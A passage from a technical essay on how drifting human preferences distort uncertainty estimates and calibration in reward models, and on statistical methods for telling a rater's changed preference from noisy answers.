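The standard error of a margin estimates how far the fitted value would typically move if the developers collected a fresh set of labels in the same way. For $n$ labels of one pair, with a share $p$ going to the first answer, it is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so the standard error is smallest there. The standard error for comparison B is $1/\sqrt{400\times 0.25}$, or 0.10, which gives a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.20. This narrow interval is centered on indifference, although the rater was never indifferent. The standard error for comparison A is 0.15, so by this measure the drifted margin is estimated more precisely than the stable one. With 40,000 labels, the interval for B would shrink to between −0.02 and 0.02.

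If anything, the standard error of 0.10 is too large. The formula treats the labels as 400 flips of a fair coin, but the rater gave 200 fairly predictable answers one way and then 200 the other. If the developers repeated the project and she changed her mind at the same point, the fitted margin would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.065. A fit to the second half alone would give −2, with an interval of 0.43 either side. That interval is more than twice as wide as the one from all 400 labels, but it contains her current preference.

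Something very similar happens in a neural reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in such models, including a Bayesian linear head, which keeps a language model's internal representations fixed and estimates only the final weights. In the full formula, each label adds certainty about those weights in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability. A label on a comparison with a predicted probability of 50% therefore adds 2.4 times as much certainty as a label on one at 88%.

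*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving this factor out to save computation. The uncertainty then depends only on which answers raters compared, not on which they preferred. A rater could reverse every preference halfway through without changing the reported uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for careless raters by letting raters differ in rationality, and it quantifies the uncertainty of one reward function for all of them. The resulting confidence intervals describe a reward that stays the same over time, so they don't account for changing preferences, however carefully a team computes them.

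### The spread of a posterior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief over possible rewards and updates it after each choice. Ghosal and colleagues write the updated belief, after a person picks $c_h$ from a set of options, as

$$P(r\mid c_h)\;\propto\;\frac{P(r)}{1+\sum_{c\neq c_h} e^{\beta\,[r(c)-r(c_h)]}}.$$

The learner becomes more confident, meaning its belief has lower entropy, as the assumed β rises (their Proposition 2). The proof considers the extremes. If β is 0, the choice is equally probable under every reward, so the learner learns nothing from it and a uniform prior stays uniform. As β grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which some other option was better, and its belief concentrates on those that remain. At a low β, it considers more rewards plausible, because the person could have made the choice by mistake under any of them.

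Suppose the learner considers only two possible rewards, one that favours the neat poem by 2 and one that favours the loose poem by 2, and starts with even odds. After the rater chooses the neat poem once, the learner gives the first reward a probability of 88% if β is 1, but only 69% if β is 0.4.

The effect of drift therefore depends on where β came from. If the developers took 0.40 from the pooled fit, the learner's belief becomes less certain for every comparison, including A, where nothing changed. If they measured β with an assigned reward, β stays at 1, and each label keeps its full weight even though half the labels are out of date.

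Giving labels full weight can make the learner absurdly certain. The two candidate rewards match the rater's two tastes, and her labels over the whole project split almost evenly between the poems. But chance will usually put one poem at least four votes ahead. If the count is 202 to 198 for the neat poem, a learner with a β of 1 becomes 99.97% sure that she likes neat rhymes. With a β of 0.4, it would be 96% sure. If the learner may consider every reward difference, not just these two, it estimates that she is indifferent, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 in the reward difference. Raising β from 1 to 3 would narrow this to 0.03.

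Ghosal and colleagues also prove, in Proposition 3, that a choice against the true reward makes that reward look exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises. If the rater's current taste is taken as the true reward, most of her early labels in comparison B are such choices.

### Agreement within an ensemble

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. The models may start from different random weights or train on different random samples of the labels. If each model trains on 400 labels sampled with replacement from those for comparison B, the models' margins will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The rater's current margin is −2, so the models' shared error is about 20 times as large as their disagreement.

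Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They split each member's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ members share and a part $u$ of its own, with the parts independent of one another. The error of the ensemble's average then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected disagreement is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$. The shared part does not appear in the disagreement, and adding members does not reduce it. Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

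They also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the members' scores alone. If you add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every member's error, the scores don't change. Finding the error takes an outside measure of quality. The noise in a single measure looks exactly like an error that the members share, so they propose comparing the ensemble with two independent measures.

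Experiments with ensembles fit this account, though they did not involve drift. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which reward hacking persisted when every member had the same fault. An ensemble's uncertainty could reflect drift if its members trained on different periods, because a model trained on the first half of the data would put comparison B at 2 and one trained on the second half would put it at −2. Members usually train on random samples instead, so each one sees data from both periods.

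### How drift comes to count as irreducible

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data reduces it. For example, nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but a few hundred rolls would show whether the die is fair.

*RewardUQ* gives a standard way to separate them. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the pair of answers and $\theta$ the model's parameters, then

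$$H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;\theta)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid X,\theta)\big].$$

The total on the left is the average loss of the best available prediction. The epistemic part, the mutual information $I$, is how much knowing the right parameters would lower that loss. The last term is the aleatoric part.

For comparison B, the total uncertainty is 0.693, the same as the loss for a coin flip. With $n$ labels for a pair, the epistemic part is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.00125 here, so the calculation classifies 99.8% of the uncertainty as irreducible. But if the model's input included whether a label came from the first or the second half, its loss would be 0.365, so the date would remove 47% of the uncertainty. Li and colleagues prove that pooling groups with different beliefs worsens the average log score by exactly the mutual information between a person's choice and their belief. With the date in place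 of the belief, this difference is 0.328 for comparison B and zero for comparison A.

"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given the model's inputs. *RewardUQ* explicitly bases its split on the assumption that preferences come from a deterministic reward function and that only the choice itself is random. Under that assumption, a change of mind can only be counted as randomness in the choice.

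Some reward models also allow for randomness in the reward by predicting a mean and a variance for each answer. A larger variance moves the predicted probability towards 50%. This is the same averaging that produces the shrinkage under bell-shaped drift, so in principle the variance could account for the drift without shrinking the mean margin. But the labels on a single pair can't determine both the mean margin and the variance. If they split 50/50, for example, they fit a mean margin of zero with any variance. Even when the model predicts a large variance, that variance doesn't indicate which taste is newer.

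*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several human ratings for each action, treats them as noisy samples of one reward, and uses their spread to measure aleatoric "preference uncertainty". If the ratings came from before and after a change of mind, this measure would count the change as noise.

### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually check a reward model's probabilities by measuring calibration on held-out labels. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins, compares each bin's average prediction with how often the predicted outcome occurred, and averages the gaps. The result depends on how the developers chose the held-out labels.

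Suppose the project lasts ten months and the rater changes her mind after five. The developers fit free rewards to labels from the first eight months. One team tests the model on labels it held out at random from those months. Another tests it on labels from the last two months.

| | Predicted | Random held-out labels, months 1–8 | Newest labels, months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A: goldfish poem | 88% | 88% | 88% |
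| Comparison B: neat poem | 60% | 60% | 12% |

In the random test, the calibration error is zero apart from sampling noise, because the held-out labels reflect the same mix of old and new tastes as the training labels. In the time-ordered test, the error is 24 percentage points, all of it from comparison B.

Even a time-ordered test can miss drift if the bins are too coarse. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong calibration from a weaker kind that can hold on average even when every forecast is wrong. In its example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. It rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecast is right on average but wrong for each kind. Similarly, the 69% from the fit with one β is right only on average over the two comparisons.

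The calibration check can also miss drift because of how it handles the order of answers. Which answer comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* enters every test pair twice, once in each order. If the model gives a pair exactly 50%, the two entries add one win and one loss to the same bin, and the pair passes the check whichever answer people chose. So if the rater's early and late labels cancel exactly and the model predicts 50% for comparison B, that comparison passes even on the newest labels. To catch this, a team has to put the better-rhymed poem first in each pair and check those pairs separately, which requires guessing in advance that the rater's preference about rhyme is what changed.

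Published calibration results for reward models don't show whether drift is a problem, because they come from tests that didn't take dates into account. *RewardUQ* trained models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. For the two model sizes whose calibration it examined closely, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the confidence bounds was below 0.01. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench's successor, where the model has to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were generally more accurate. This link was strongest for staying on topic and for safety, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

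Some methods train models to predict the pooled frequency directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to output the probability that people will prefer an answer, and where several annotations exist, it uses their average as the correct probability. If tastes changed while the annotations were being collected, even a judge that matches this average perfectly will give out-of-date estimates.

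#### Evidence from time-ordered tests

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, compared random and time-ordered tests of three models that predict ad clicks, using ten days of logs covering 40.4 million ad impressions. For logistic regression, the calibration error was 0.0051 on the random split and 0.0092 on the day after training. Over three runs of this model, the random-split error was 55% to 62% of the time-ordered error. For the two neural networks, the ratio varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. Across all models, training windows and test days, the random split gave the lower error in 20 to 23 of 24 cases, depending on the run.

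Liu expected the error to grow as the test day moved further from training, but it didn't grow steadily for any model. A single time-ordered test may therefore fall on an unusually good or bad day. Clicks also change with the mix of websites and visitors, so these errors don't measure changes in taste.

Trying to correct for drift by adjusting the probabilities to match recent labels can make calibration worse. When Liu did this with the previous six hours of data, calibration got worse in about a third of cases. Using twelve hours removed most of the harm, and using 24 hours brought some of it back. A more basic problem for reward models is that the usual corrections preserve the order of the predictions. They can lower the neat poem's 60% to 50%, but they can't lower it to 12% while raising the loose poem's 40% to 88%.

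In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in sessions of 60 comparisons spread over up to two weeks. Of these people, 404 completed at least three sessions. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to one session of each person's choices and tested it on the later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median, the error rate rose significantly with distance from the training session in three of four tests, with a weaker trend in the fourth. The rise was smaller for everyone else. The study measured prediction errors, not calibration, but it shows that a model of one person's preferences can become less accurate within days.

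Evidence from a much larger population is mixed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous language models and pick a winner, call a tie or reject both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A reward model that had learned the rejection rate from the 2023 votes would have underestimated the 2024 rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

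Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat in 2024; the 95% interval for the change over seven months was about 2 points either way. This is reassuring for reward models, which learn from which answer wins. The share had fallen by up to 9 points in 2023, but that figure comes from few votes and a small set of early models. Because the share averages over every kind of prompt, it could have stayed flat even if people had come to like one quality less and another more. The vote log contained no text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check for this.

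### Decisions that rely on confidence

Some systems decline to act, or ask a person, when the reward model is unsure. Suppose a system abstains unless the predicted probability is at least 65%. With free rewards and a reversal halfway through, it sensibly abstains on rhyme. With one β, it chooses the neat poem at 69%, as it would with free rewards if the rater had changed her mind three quarters of the way through. An abstention rule therefore works best when the old and new labels happen to cancel, and fails when a change is recent.

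A rule based on intervals does no better here. The fit with one β puts the neat poem's margin at 0.8, with a nominal 95% interval of ±0.15. The interval is narrow because all 800 labels help to determine β. Developers who want to discourage reward hacking often subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward, but even the lower end of this interval favours the neat poem by 0.65, so the penalty has little effect.

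*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* penalizes the spread of people's ratings. Doing the same for labels would at least discount the right comparison, B, since its labels vary more than those for comparison A. But like the KL penalty, a discount can only weaken the outdated preference, not supply the current one. It would also weaken the reward on any comparison that people simply find difficult.

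The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters most when a system chooses what to ask next. A rule that selects predictions near 50% will keep returning to comparison B, where new labels would help. But a rule that selects for high epistemic uncertainty would choose any pair with fewer than 400 labels first, because $1/(2n)$ depends only on the number of labels and is about 0.00125 for both comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) takes a similar approach for control tasks. It isolates the epistemic part of its reward ensemble's uncertainty and uses it to guide exploration, which saves effort if people's preferences stay fixed.

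Collecting new labels also corrects the estimate slowly if the developers pool them with the old ones. Starting from an even split of 400 labels, they would need about 620 more to move comparison B's fitted margin from 0 to −1, half the strength of the current preference.

The assumed β can also change which type of question a robot asks. Ghosal and colleagues had a simulated robot ask for either comparisons or demonstrations, depending on which would teach it more. Comparisons were more informative when β was low and demonstrations when it was high, even when the person was equally consistent in both types of feedback. If drift has lowered the estimated β, such a robot could keep asking for comparisons when a demonstration would be more informative.

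*PEARL* is designed to lower confidence again after preferences change. It learns which of several AI answers to show a user, and receives a rating only for the answer shown. In a conventional system, every rating reduces the uncertainty about similar answers, whether or not it matched the prediction. After a simulated change in preferences, the model's errors on helpfulness, factuality and fluency, which it had learned well, were largest for users who cared most about those qualities. *PEARL* therefore adds uncertainty back when the prediction error exceeds that user's recent average. The increase is proportional to the squared error and applies only to answers similar to the one rated.

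With 1,500 users, 21 language models and moderate drift, this method scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 2.5 points higher than the best conventional method. A model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from picking at random. But an unexpected rating triggers the correction whether the user has changed their mind or made a mistake, and the correction ran on about 40% of interactions.

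## How to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer

A rater who guesses and a rater who changes her mind halfway through can leave the same set of labels. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same question again after both short and long gaps. If a rater's answers differ within an hour, the cause is usually noise, but over months her preference may also have changed. If disagreement is more common across months than within an hour, the excess is evidence of change.

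### Five hard cases

Real labelling projects produce cases that strain the distinction between noise and drift, a change in the reward that a rater's choices express.

Fatigue mostly adds noise. This is easiest to see when every question has a right answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) analysed data from 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered. Presumably their understanding of the categories hadn't changed, so these workers became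 less reliable without drifting.

Tired people may also apply a different standard. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become careless, which would be noise, or more cautious about doubtful cases, which would be a changed standard. Either would lower the share of healthy cases cleared, so telling them apart also requires the share of cancers caught.

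Learning the task can produce either drift or noise. If a rater at first thinks she should reward poetic language and later realizes she should reward useful answers, her ratings express two different rewards, which is drift even though her own tastes never changed. If she understood the task from the start but clicked the wrong button while getting used to the screen, her early mistakes are noise.

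**Revised instructions** cause drift in the same sense, because a reward model learns only what raters' choices express, even if their real preferences haven't changed. This case is the easiest to handle because the developers know the date of the change.

A new group of raters shifts the labels in the same way that changing preferences would, even though no individual rater's preferences have changed. Records of who gave each label are enough to tell the two apart.

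**Preferences formed while answering** are the most disputed case. Someone who has never compared two poems about a goldfish may have no preference until a researcher asks for one. In their kidney-allocation study, Keswani and colleagues found that many people relied more heavily on their favourite consideration in later sessions. They suggest that people may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they work out what they think, which would make their later choices the better guide. Alternatively, people may simplify because they are tired, and then the earlier choices would be better. The dispute is also about what counts as a preference. If a preference exists only once a person has settled on it, the early answers are noise with no preference behind them. But if a provisional leaning counts, those answers sincerely express a preference that later changed.

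A related problem arises when people have a preference but are still discovering it. Suppose a rater will eventually prefer one poem to another by a margin of 2, but her margin is only 0.5 for the first half of the project. She picks the preferred poem 62% of the time at first and 88% later. A tiring rater might go from 88% to 62%. Pooling each rater's labels gives 75% and a fitted margin of 1.1 in both cases, although the learning rater's preference is better estimated from her late labels and the tiring rater's from the early ones. Keswani and colleagues point to methods that explicitly model a person's learning, so that an AI system can aim for the preference the person will eventually form. Such a method would make matters worse if it mistook a tiring rater for a learning one.

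### Why one label per comparison isn't enough

In comparison B, the goldfish rater's margin for the neat poem reverses from 2 to −2 halfway through. Each poem therefore wins half the time, as it would if she had guessed throughout. The split would be the same if her margin reversed from 50 to −50 and she made no mistakes.

If each comparison gets only one label and nobody records the date, the data can't show whether a rater would answer the same question the same way twice. Random guessing and a reversed preference both give every label a probability of one half, so their likelihoods are equal on any such dataset, however large.

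The dates of the labels help if all the raters changed their preference at about the same time. The neat poem would win 88% of the early comparisons and 12% of the late ones, which guessing can't explain. But if half the raters turned against rhyme while the other half came to like it, the poem's share of wins would stay at 50% every month. Developers would then need dated labels for each rater. Even these would show no trend if a rater's taste varies with her mood from one session to the next.

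Developers could also treat different comparisons about rhyme as repeats of one question, but the poems differ in other ways, and any effect of those differences on raters' answers that the model doesn't capture will look like noise. Repeating the identical comparison avoids this problem.

### Asking twice in the same session

Psychologists who study choices between gambles developed the true-and-error model to separate changes of preference from mistakes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a short block of questions but may differ between blocks, and that mistakes are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, if researchers ask the same question twice in a block, with other questions in between, only a mistake can make the two answers differ.

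Call each block a session. Let $p$ be the share of sessions in which the rater truly prefers the neat poem, and $e$ the chance of a mistake on any one answer. Then

$$P(\text{neat twice})=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2,$$

$$P(\text{loose twice})=(1-p)(1-e)^2+p\,e^2,$$

$$P(\text{one of each})=2e(1-e).$$

She picks the neat poem twice if she prefers it and makes no mistakes, or if she prefers the loose one and makes two. The last formula doesn't contain $p$, so we can calculate the error rate from the rate of disagreement within sessions, whatever her preferences were and however often they changed.

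In comparison B, a margin of 2 in either direction means an error rate of 12%, so her two answers should disagree in $2\times0.12\times0.88$, or 21%, of sessions. If she were guessing, they would disagree in 50%. For 200 sessions drawn evenly from both halves of the project, the expected counts are:

| | Neat poem twice | Loose poem twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal halfway, 12% error rate | 79 | 79 | 42 |
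| Guessing throughout | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each row contains 400 labels, 200 for each poem, so a reward model fitted to the labels alone would be the same for both raters. The repeats can also be used to estimate how strong the preference is, which pooling hides. An error rate of 12% corresponds to a margin of 2, the size of her margin in each half.

Far fewer than 200 sessions are enough to detect so large a change. In 20 sessions, a rater who guesses has about a 2% chance of disagreeing with herself five times or fewer, while the rater who reversed has about a 77% chance.

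Birnbaum tested the true-and-error model on data from 327 people who each chose twice between the same ten pairs of gambles. For one pair, 71 people changed their answer the second time, whereas about 146 would have if each person's two answers were unrelated. The model fitted this pair well with an error rate of 12%, the same as the goldfish rater's. It also fitted the other nine pairs, while the assumption of unrelated answers failed badly for all ten. Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer the safer gamble, so the result separates noise from differences between people. To detect a change in one person's preferences, researchers have to follow that person over many sessions.

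#### Mistakes, changes and bad habits

*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) uses two invented people, Jane and Joe, to show how the method works for individuals. Each of them faces 20 blocks, and each block contains two versions of a choice between a better and a worse gamble. The better gamble offers at least as good a chance of winning any given prize or a larger one.

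Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40 (33%). She picks it twice in 2 blocks, once in 9 and never in 9. The 9 blocks in which her two choices differ imply an error rate of 34%, which would produce about 2.3 blocks with two wrong choices by chance. She has 2, so mistakes are enough to explain all her wrong choices.

Joe picks the worse gamble less often, 12 times out of 40. He picks it twice in 4 blocks, once in 4 and never in 12. At his 11% error rate, mistakes alone would produce only about 0.25 blocks with two wrong choices. Birnbaum and Bahra conclude that he truly preferred the worse gamble in about 24% of the blocks, and suggest that he may have learned to avoid it during the study. Someone comparing only the totals would see two people with similar error rates and miss that Joe's preference probably changed.

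A "true preference" in this model is whatever choice a person reliably repeats, even if it is unwise. When Birnbaum and Bahra gave 102 students choices between a better and a worse gamble, the median student picked the worse one 69% of the time, and 67 students picked it twice in a block more often than they avoided it twice. Their choices were consistent but not rational under most theories of rational choice.

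The model also predicts that, within a session, a rater will switch from the neat poem to the loose one about as often as from the loose one to the neat one. If she switches from neat to loose 14 times and from loose to neat only twice, her preference probably changed during the sessions, or the order of the questions influenced her.

#### Where the method can go wrong with preference labels

Raters may remember their earlier answers. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second study, at least 107 other questions separated any two presentations of the same choice. But a poem is easier to remember than a gamble with three possible prizes. Suppose an indifferent rater guesses the first time, then remembers her guess and repeats it for the rest of the session to seem consistent. In the next session, she guesses afresh. The model would estimate her error rate as zero and attribute any differences between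 sessions to changes in her preferences.

The simple version of the model also cannot represent a preference that weakens without reversing. The rater whose margin for a poem fell from 3 to 1 always preferred it, but her chance of picking the other poem rose from 5% to 27%. Across the whole project, her answers within a session would disagree 24% of the time. A model with one error rate would estimate that rate at 14%, miss the weakening, and wrongly conclude that she truly preferred the other poem in about 2% of sessions. Researchers can let the error rate differ between early and late sessions, but a higher rate could still come from either a weaker preference or less care.

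### When preferences wander between sessions

The basic model allows a different preference in every session but doesn't describe how one preference leads to the next. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) add a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to each possible preference depends only on the current one. They contrast gradual change with three alternatives: a preference redrawn at random for each session, a preference redrawn at random for each answer, and a fixed preference with errors.

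These possibilities predict different rates of disagreement between answers, depending on how much time separates them. The table shows the predicted rates for comparison B, assuming that each poem wins half the time overall and that the error rate is 12%, except in the case of guessing.

| | Same session | Next session | Ten sessions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of switching taste between sessions | 21% | 27% | 47% |
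| One reversal, after session 10 of 20 | 21% | 24% | 79% |
| New taste drawn for each session | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| New taste drawn for each answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed indifference, so every answer is a guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating a question within a session shows how much of the variation in a rater's answers is noise, and repeating it across sessions shows how the preference changes. Without the repeats within a session, a preference that was redrawn at random for each session would look like guessing.

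The last two rows are identical, so no amount of repetition can separate them. Birnbaum gives a similar example with three gambles, where a model with one fixed set of preferences plus errors makes the same predictions as a model with no errors and a new preference on every trial. What counts as change rather than noise therefore depends on how close together researchers can repeat a question. A preference that lasts less time than the gap between two repeats will count as noise, even if the person answered sincerely each time. This matters little for a reward model, since nobody could use a preference that has vanished by the next question.

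Birnbaum and Wan tested the approach on several simulated datasets in which people chose each gamble about equally often but for different reasons, some following rules that allow circular preferences and some not. They could not tell from the overall choice frequencies which rule had produced the data, but they could from the patterns of repeated answers. Their Markov process uses the same switching probabilities at all times, so it suits preferences that shift back and forth better than a sudden change on the day the instructions were revised.

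#### Answers that change together

A change of taste should also alter many answers at once. Birnbaum illustrates this with five gambles that trade a higher prize against a lower chance of winning it. Gradually changing one number, which governs how the person weighs probabilities, eventually reverses the whole ranking, so every choice between two of the gambles flips even though the person has made no mistakes.

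Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, reports that 18 of 136 people in his experiments with Bahra reversed all 20 of their choices between one block and another, and one person reversed all 60 choices across three sets. If the answers had been independent, the chance of reversing all 20 between two given blocks would be less than one in a million.

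For the goldfish rater, researchers could include the same ten comparisons about rhyme in every session. If she guesses, about five of her ten answers will change between any two sessions, give or take one or two. If she reversed her preference halfway through, about two will change between sessions in the same half and about eight between sessions in different halves. The average number of changes may be the same in both cases, but the number varies much more across pairs of sessions if she reversed.

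### The dispute over independent choices

Researchers disagree about how common preference changes are in ordinary experiments. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked 18 people to choose between pairs of lotteries, presenting each pair 20 times in a single sitting of about 800 choices. They assumed that each answer was drawn independently from that person's own mixture of rankings, with probabilities that stayed the same throughout. Birnbaum reanalysed one of their three sets of lotteries and found that for 15 of the 18 people, answers agreed less the further apart in time they were. The median correlation between agreement and distance in time was −0.58.

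Regenwetter's group responded in *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013). They applied an older test, which counts how often a person's choice switches between consecutive presentations of the same pair. Only about 3% of its 540 results were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also objected that Birnbaum's tests had unknown false-alarm rates. In their simulations of unrelated answers, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time. No participant showed a significant violation in all three sets of lotteries, even though the sets were mixed together in the same sitting. The group argued that any real violations might be very small.

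Birnbaum answered that 29 of his 108 test results were significant, when chance would produce about five. He also pointed out that testing each pair of lotteries separately can't detect several answers changing together.

Counting switches is a weak test with so few answers per pair. If the goldfish rater judged comparison B 20 times and reversed halfway, she would switch about 4.6 times on average, compared with 9.5 if she were guessing. That difference is only slightly larger than the two standard errors the test requires, so it would often miss even a complete reversal. If her margin had gone from 1 to −1, she would switch about 7.7 times, and the test would rarely detect the change. However, the inaccuracies in Birnbaum's false-alarm rates are far too small to raise the number of significant results from five to 29. The evidence therefore favours some dependence over time, although Cha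 and colleagues are right that a significant result doesn't show that the dependence is large.

Regenwetter's model attributes all variation in choices to changing preferences, while a reward model with a constant reward attributes all of it to error. The overall choice frequencies can't show that either assumption is wrong. The experiment did not repeat any pair within a block, so its data can't be used to separate change from error.

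### Separating noise from change with three sessions

If repeating measurements within a session is impractical, measuring once in each of three sessions can sometimes work instead. The sociologist David Heise published this method in 1969 in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*. The method requires a score for each rater in each session, such as the share of rhyme comparisons in which the rater picks the neater poem.

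Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation, across raters, between their scores in sessions 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs of sessions. (With two numbers attached, $r$ is a correlation here, not a reward.) Reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between raters rather than noise. Stability, $q$, is the correlation between the raters' true scores at two times. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, while change accumulates:

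$$r_{12}=\rho\,q_{12},\qquad r_{23}=\rho\,q_{23},\qquad r_{13}=\rho\,q_{12}\,q_{23}.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves

$$\rho=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}.$$

Suppose the scores correlate at 0.60 between neighbouring sessions and 0.45 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.36/0.45, or 0.80, and stability between neighbouring sessions is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If the scores had been equally noisy but nobody's preferences had changed, all three correlations would be 0.80. If noise alone had lowered the correlations, the one between the first and third sessions would also be 0.60.

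The method gives the same result as the true-and-error model when the assumptions of both hold. In a large group of raters who each have a 10% chance of switching taste between sessions and a 12% error rate, answers to comparison B correlate at 0.46 between neighbouring sessions and 0.37 between the first and third, so the formula gives 0.58. Two answers from the same rater within one session would disagree 21% of the time, so they would also correlate at 0.58.

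Heise's formula assumes that errors in different sessions are unrelated and that the true score in session 3 depends on session 1 only through session 2. If raters remember their answers from the previous session but not from the one before that, $r_{12}$ and $r_{23}$ rise while $r_{13}$ doesn't, and the formula overstates reliability. If tastes change and then change back, the formula understates reliability because it treats the change as noise. For example, suppose raters want different things at weekends, and the sessions fall on a Monday, a Saturday and the next Monday. If true scores correlate perfectly between the two Mondays but only at 0.5 between either Monday and the Saturday, the formula gives about 0.15 when the real reliability is 0.58.

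The stability estimates are valid only if reliability also stays constant across sessions. If it varies, the formula still gives the reliability of the middle session, but the changes in reliability distort the stability estimates. Raters who are tired by the third session can look as if their tastes have changed.

Sampling error can also change the result considerably. With 100 raters, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.08. If $r_{13}$ were 0.37 and the other two correlations stayed the same, the estimated reliability would be 0.97. If $r_{13}$ were 0.53, it would be 0.68. Below 0.36, the estimate would exceed 1, which is impossible for a reliability.

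Correlations also don't show changes that all raters share. If every rater's score for rhyme fell by the same amount, all three correlations would stay the same. The method can detect raters changing relative to each other, but developers also have to check the average score to see whether the whole group has turned against rhyme.

### Change and noise in a series of scores

With many sessions from one rater, we can use the order of her scores to separate change from noise. Piray and Daw, who study how people learn from uncertain outcomes, call movement in the underlying quantity volatility and noise in each observation of it stochasticity. Both make observations more variable, but volatility makes successive observations more correlated, because a change in the underlying quantity carries over to later observations. Stochasticity makes them less correlated, because the noise in one observation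 is independent of the noise in the next.

In the simplest model, the rater's true taste $x_t$ takes a random step with variance $v$ before each session, and her observed score $y_t$ adds independent noise with variance $w$:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\text{step},\qquad y_t=x_t+\text{noise}.$$

The difference between one score and the next has variance $v+2w$, since it contains one step and two doses of noise. Noise that raises a score makes the difference before it larger and the difference after it smaller by the same amount. Successive differences therefore have a correlation of

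$$-\frac{w}{v+2w}.$$

This correlation is −0.5 if the scores vary only because of noise and 0 if they vary only because of change. Suppose three raters' differences all have a variance of 3, one from pure change ($v=3$, $w=0$), one from pure noise ($v=0$, $w=1.5$) and one from a mixture ($v=1$, $w=1$). We can't tell the raters apart by the size of their differences, but we can by their correlations, which are 0, −0.5 and −0.33. The fluctuating decision criterion in Vloeberghs and colleagues' perception experiments can be identified for a similar reason, since its value carries over from one trial to the next.

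The distinction determines how far a learner should move its estimate after a surprising score. Once the best estimate under this model has settled down, it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new score, and that fraction depends only on $v/w$. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is 62%. When the noise variance is 100 times as large, it is just under 10%. Piray and Daw's main argument is that a learner has to estimate both variances together. A learner that ignores noise will treat every slip as a change of taste, and one that ignores change will treat a real change as a run of slips. Either a slip or a real change could produce a single surprising answer, but the answers that follow can show which it was.

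Labelling projects rarely produce long series. With 20 sessions, chance typically moves the correlation between successive differences by about 0.2, which is more than the gap between pure noise at −0.5 and the even mixture at −0.33. Researchers can pool the correlations of many raters if the raters have similar amounts of noise and change.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

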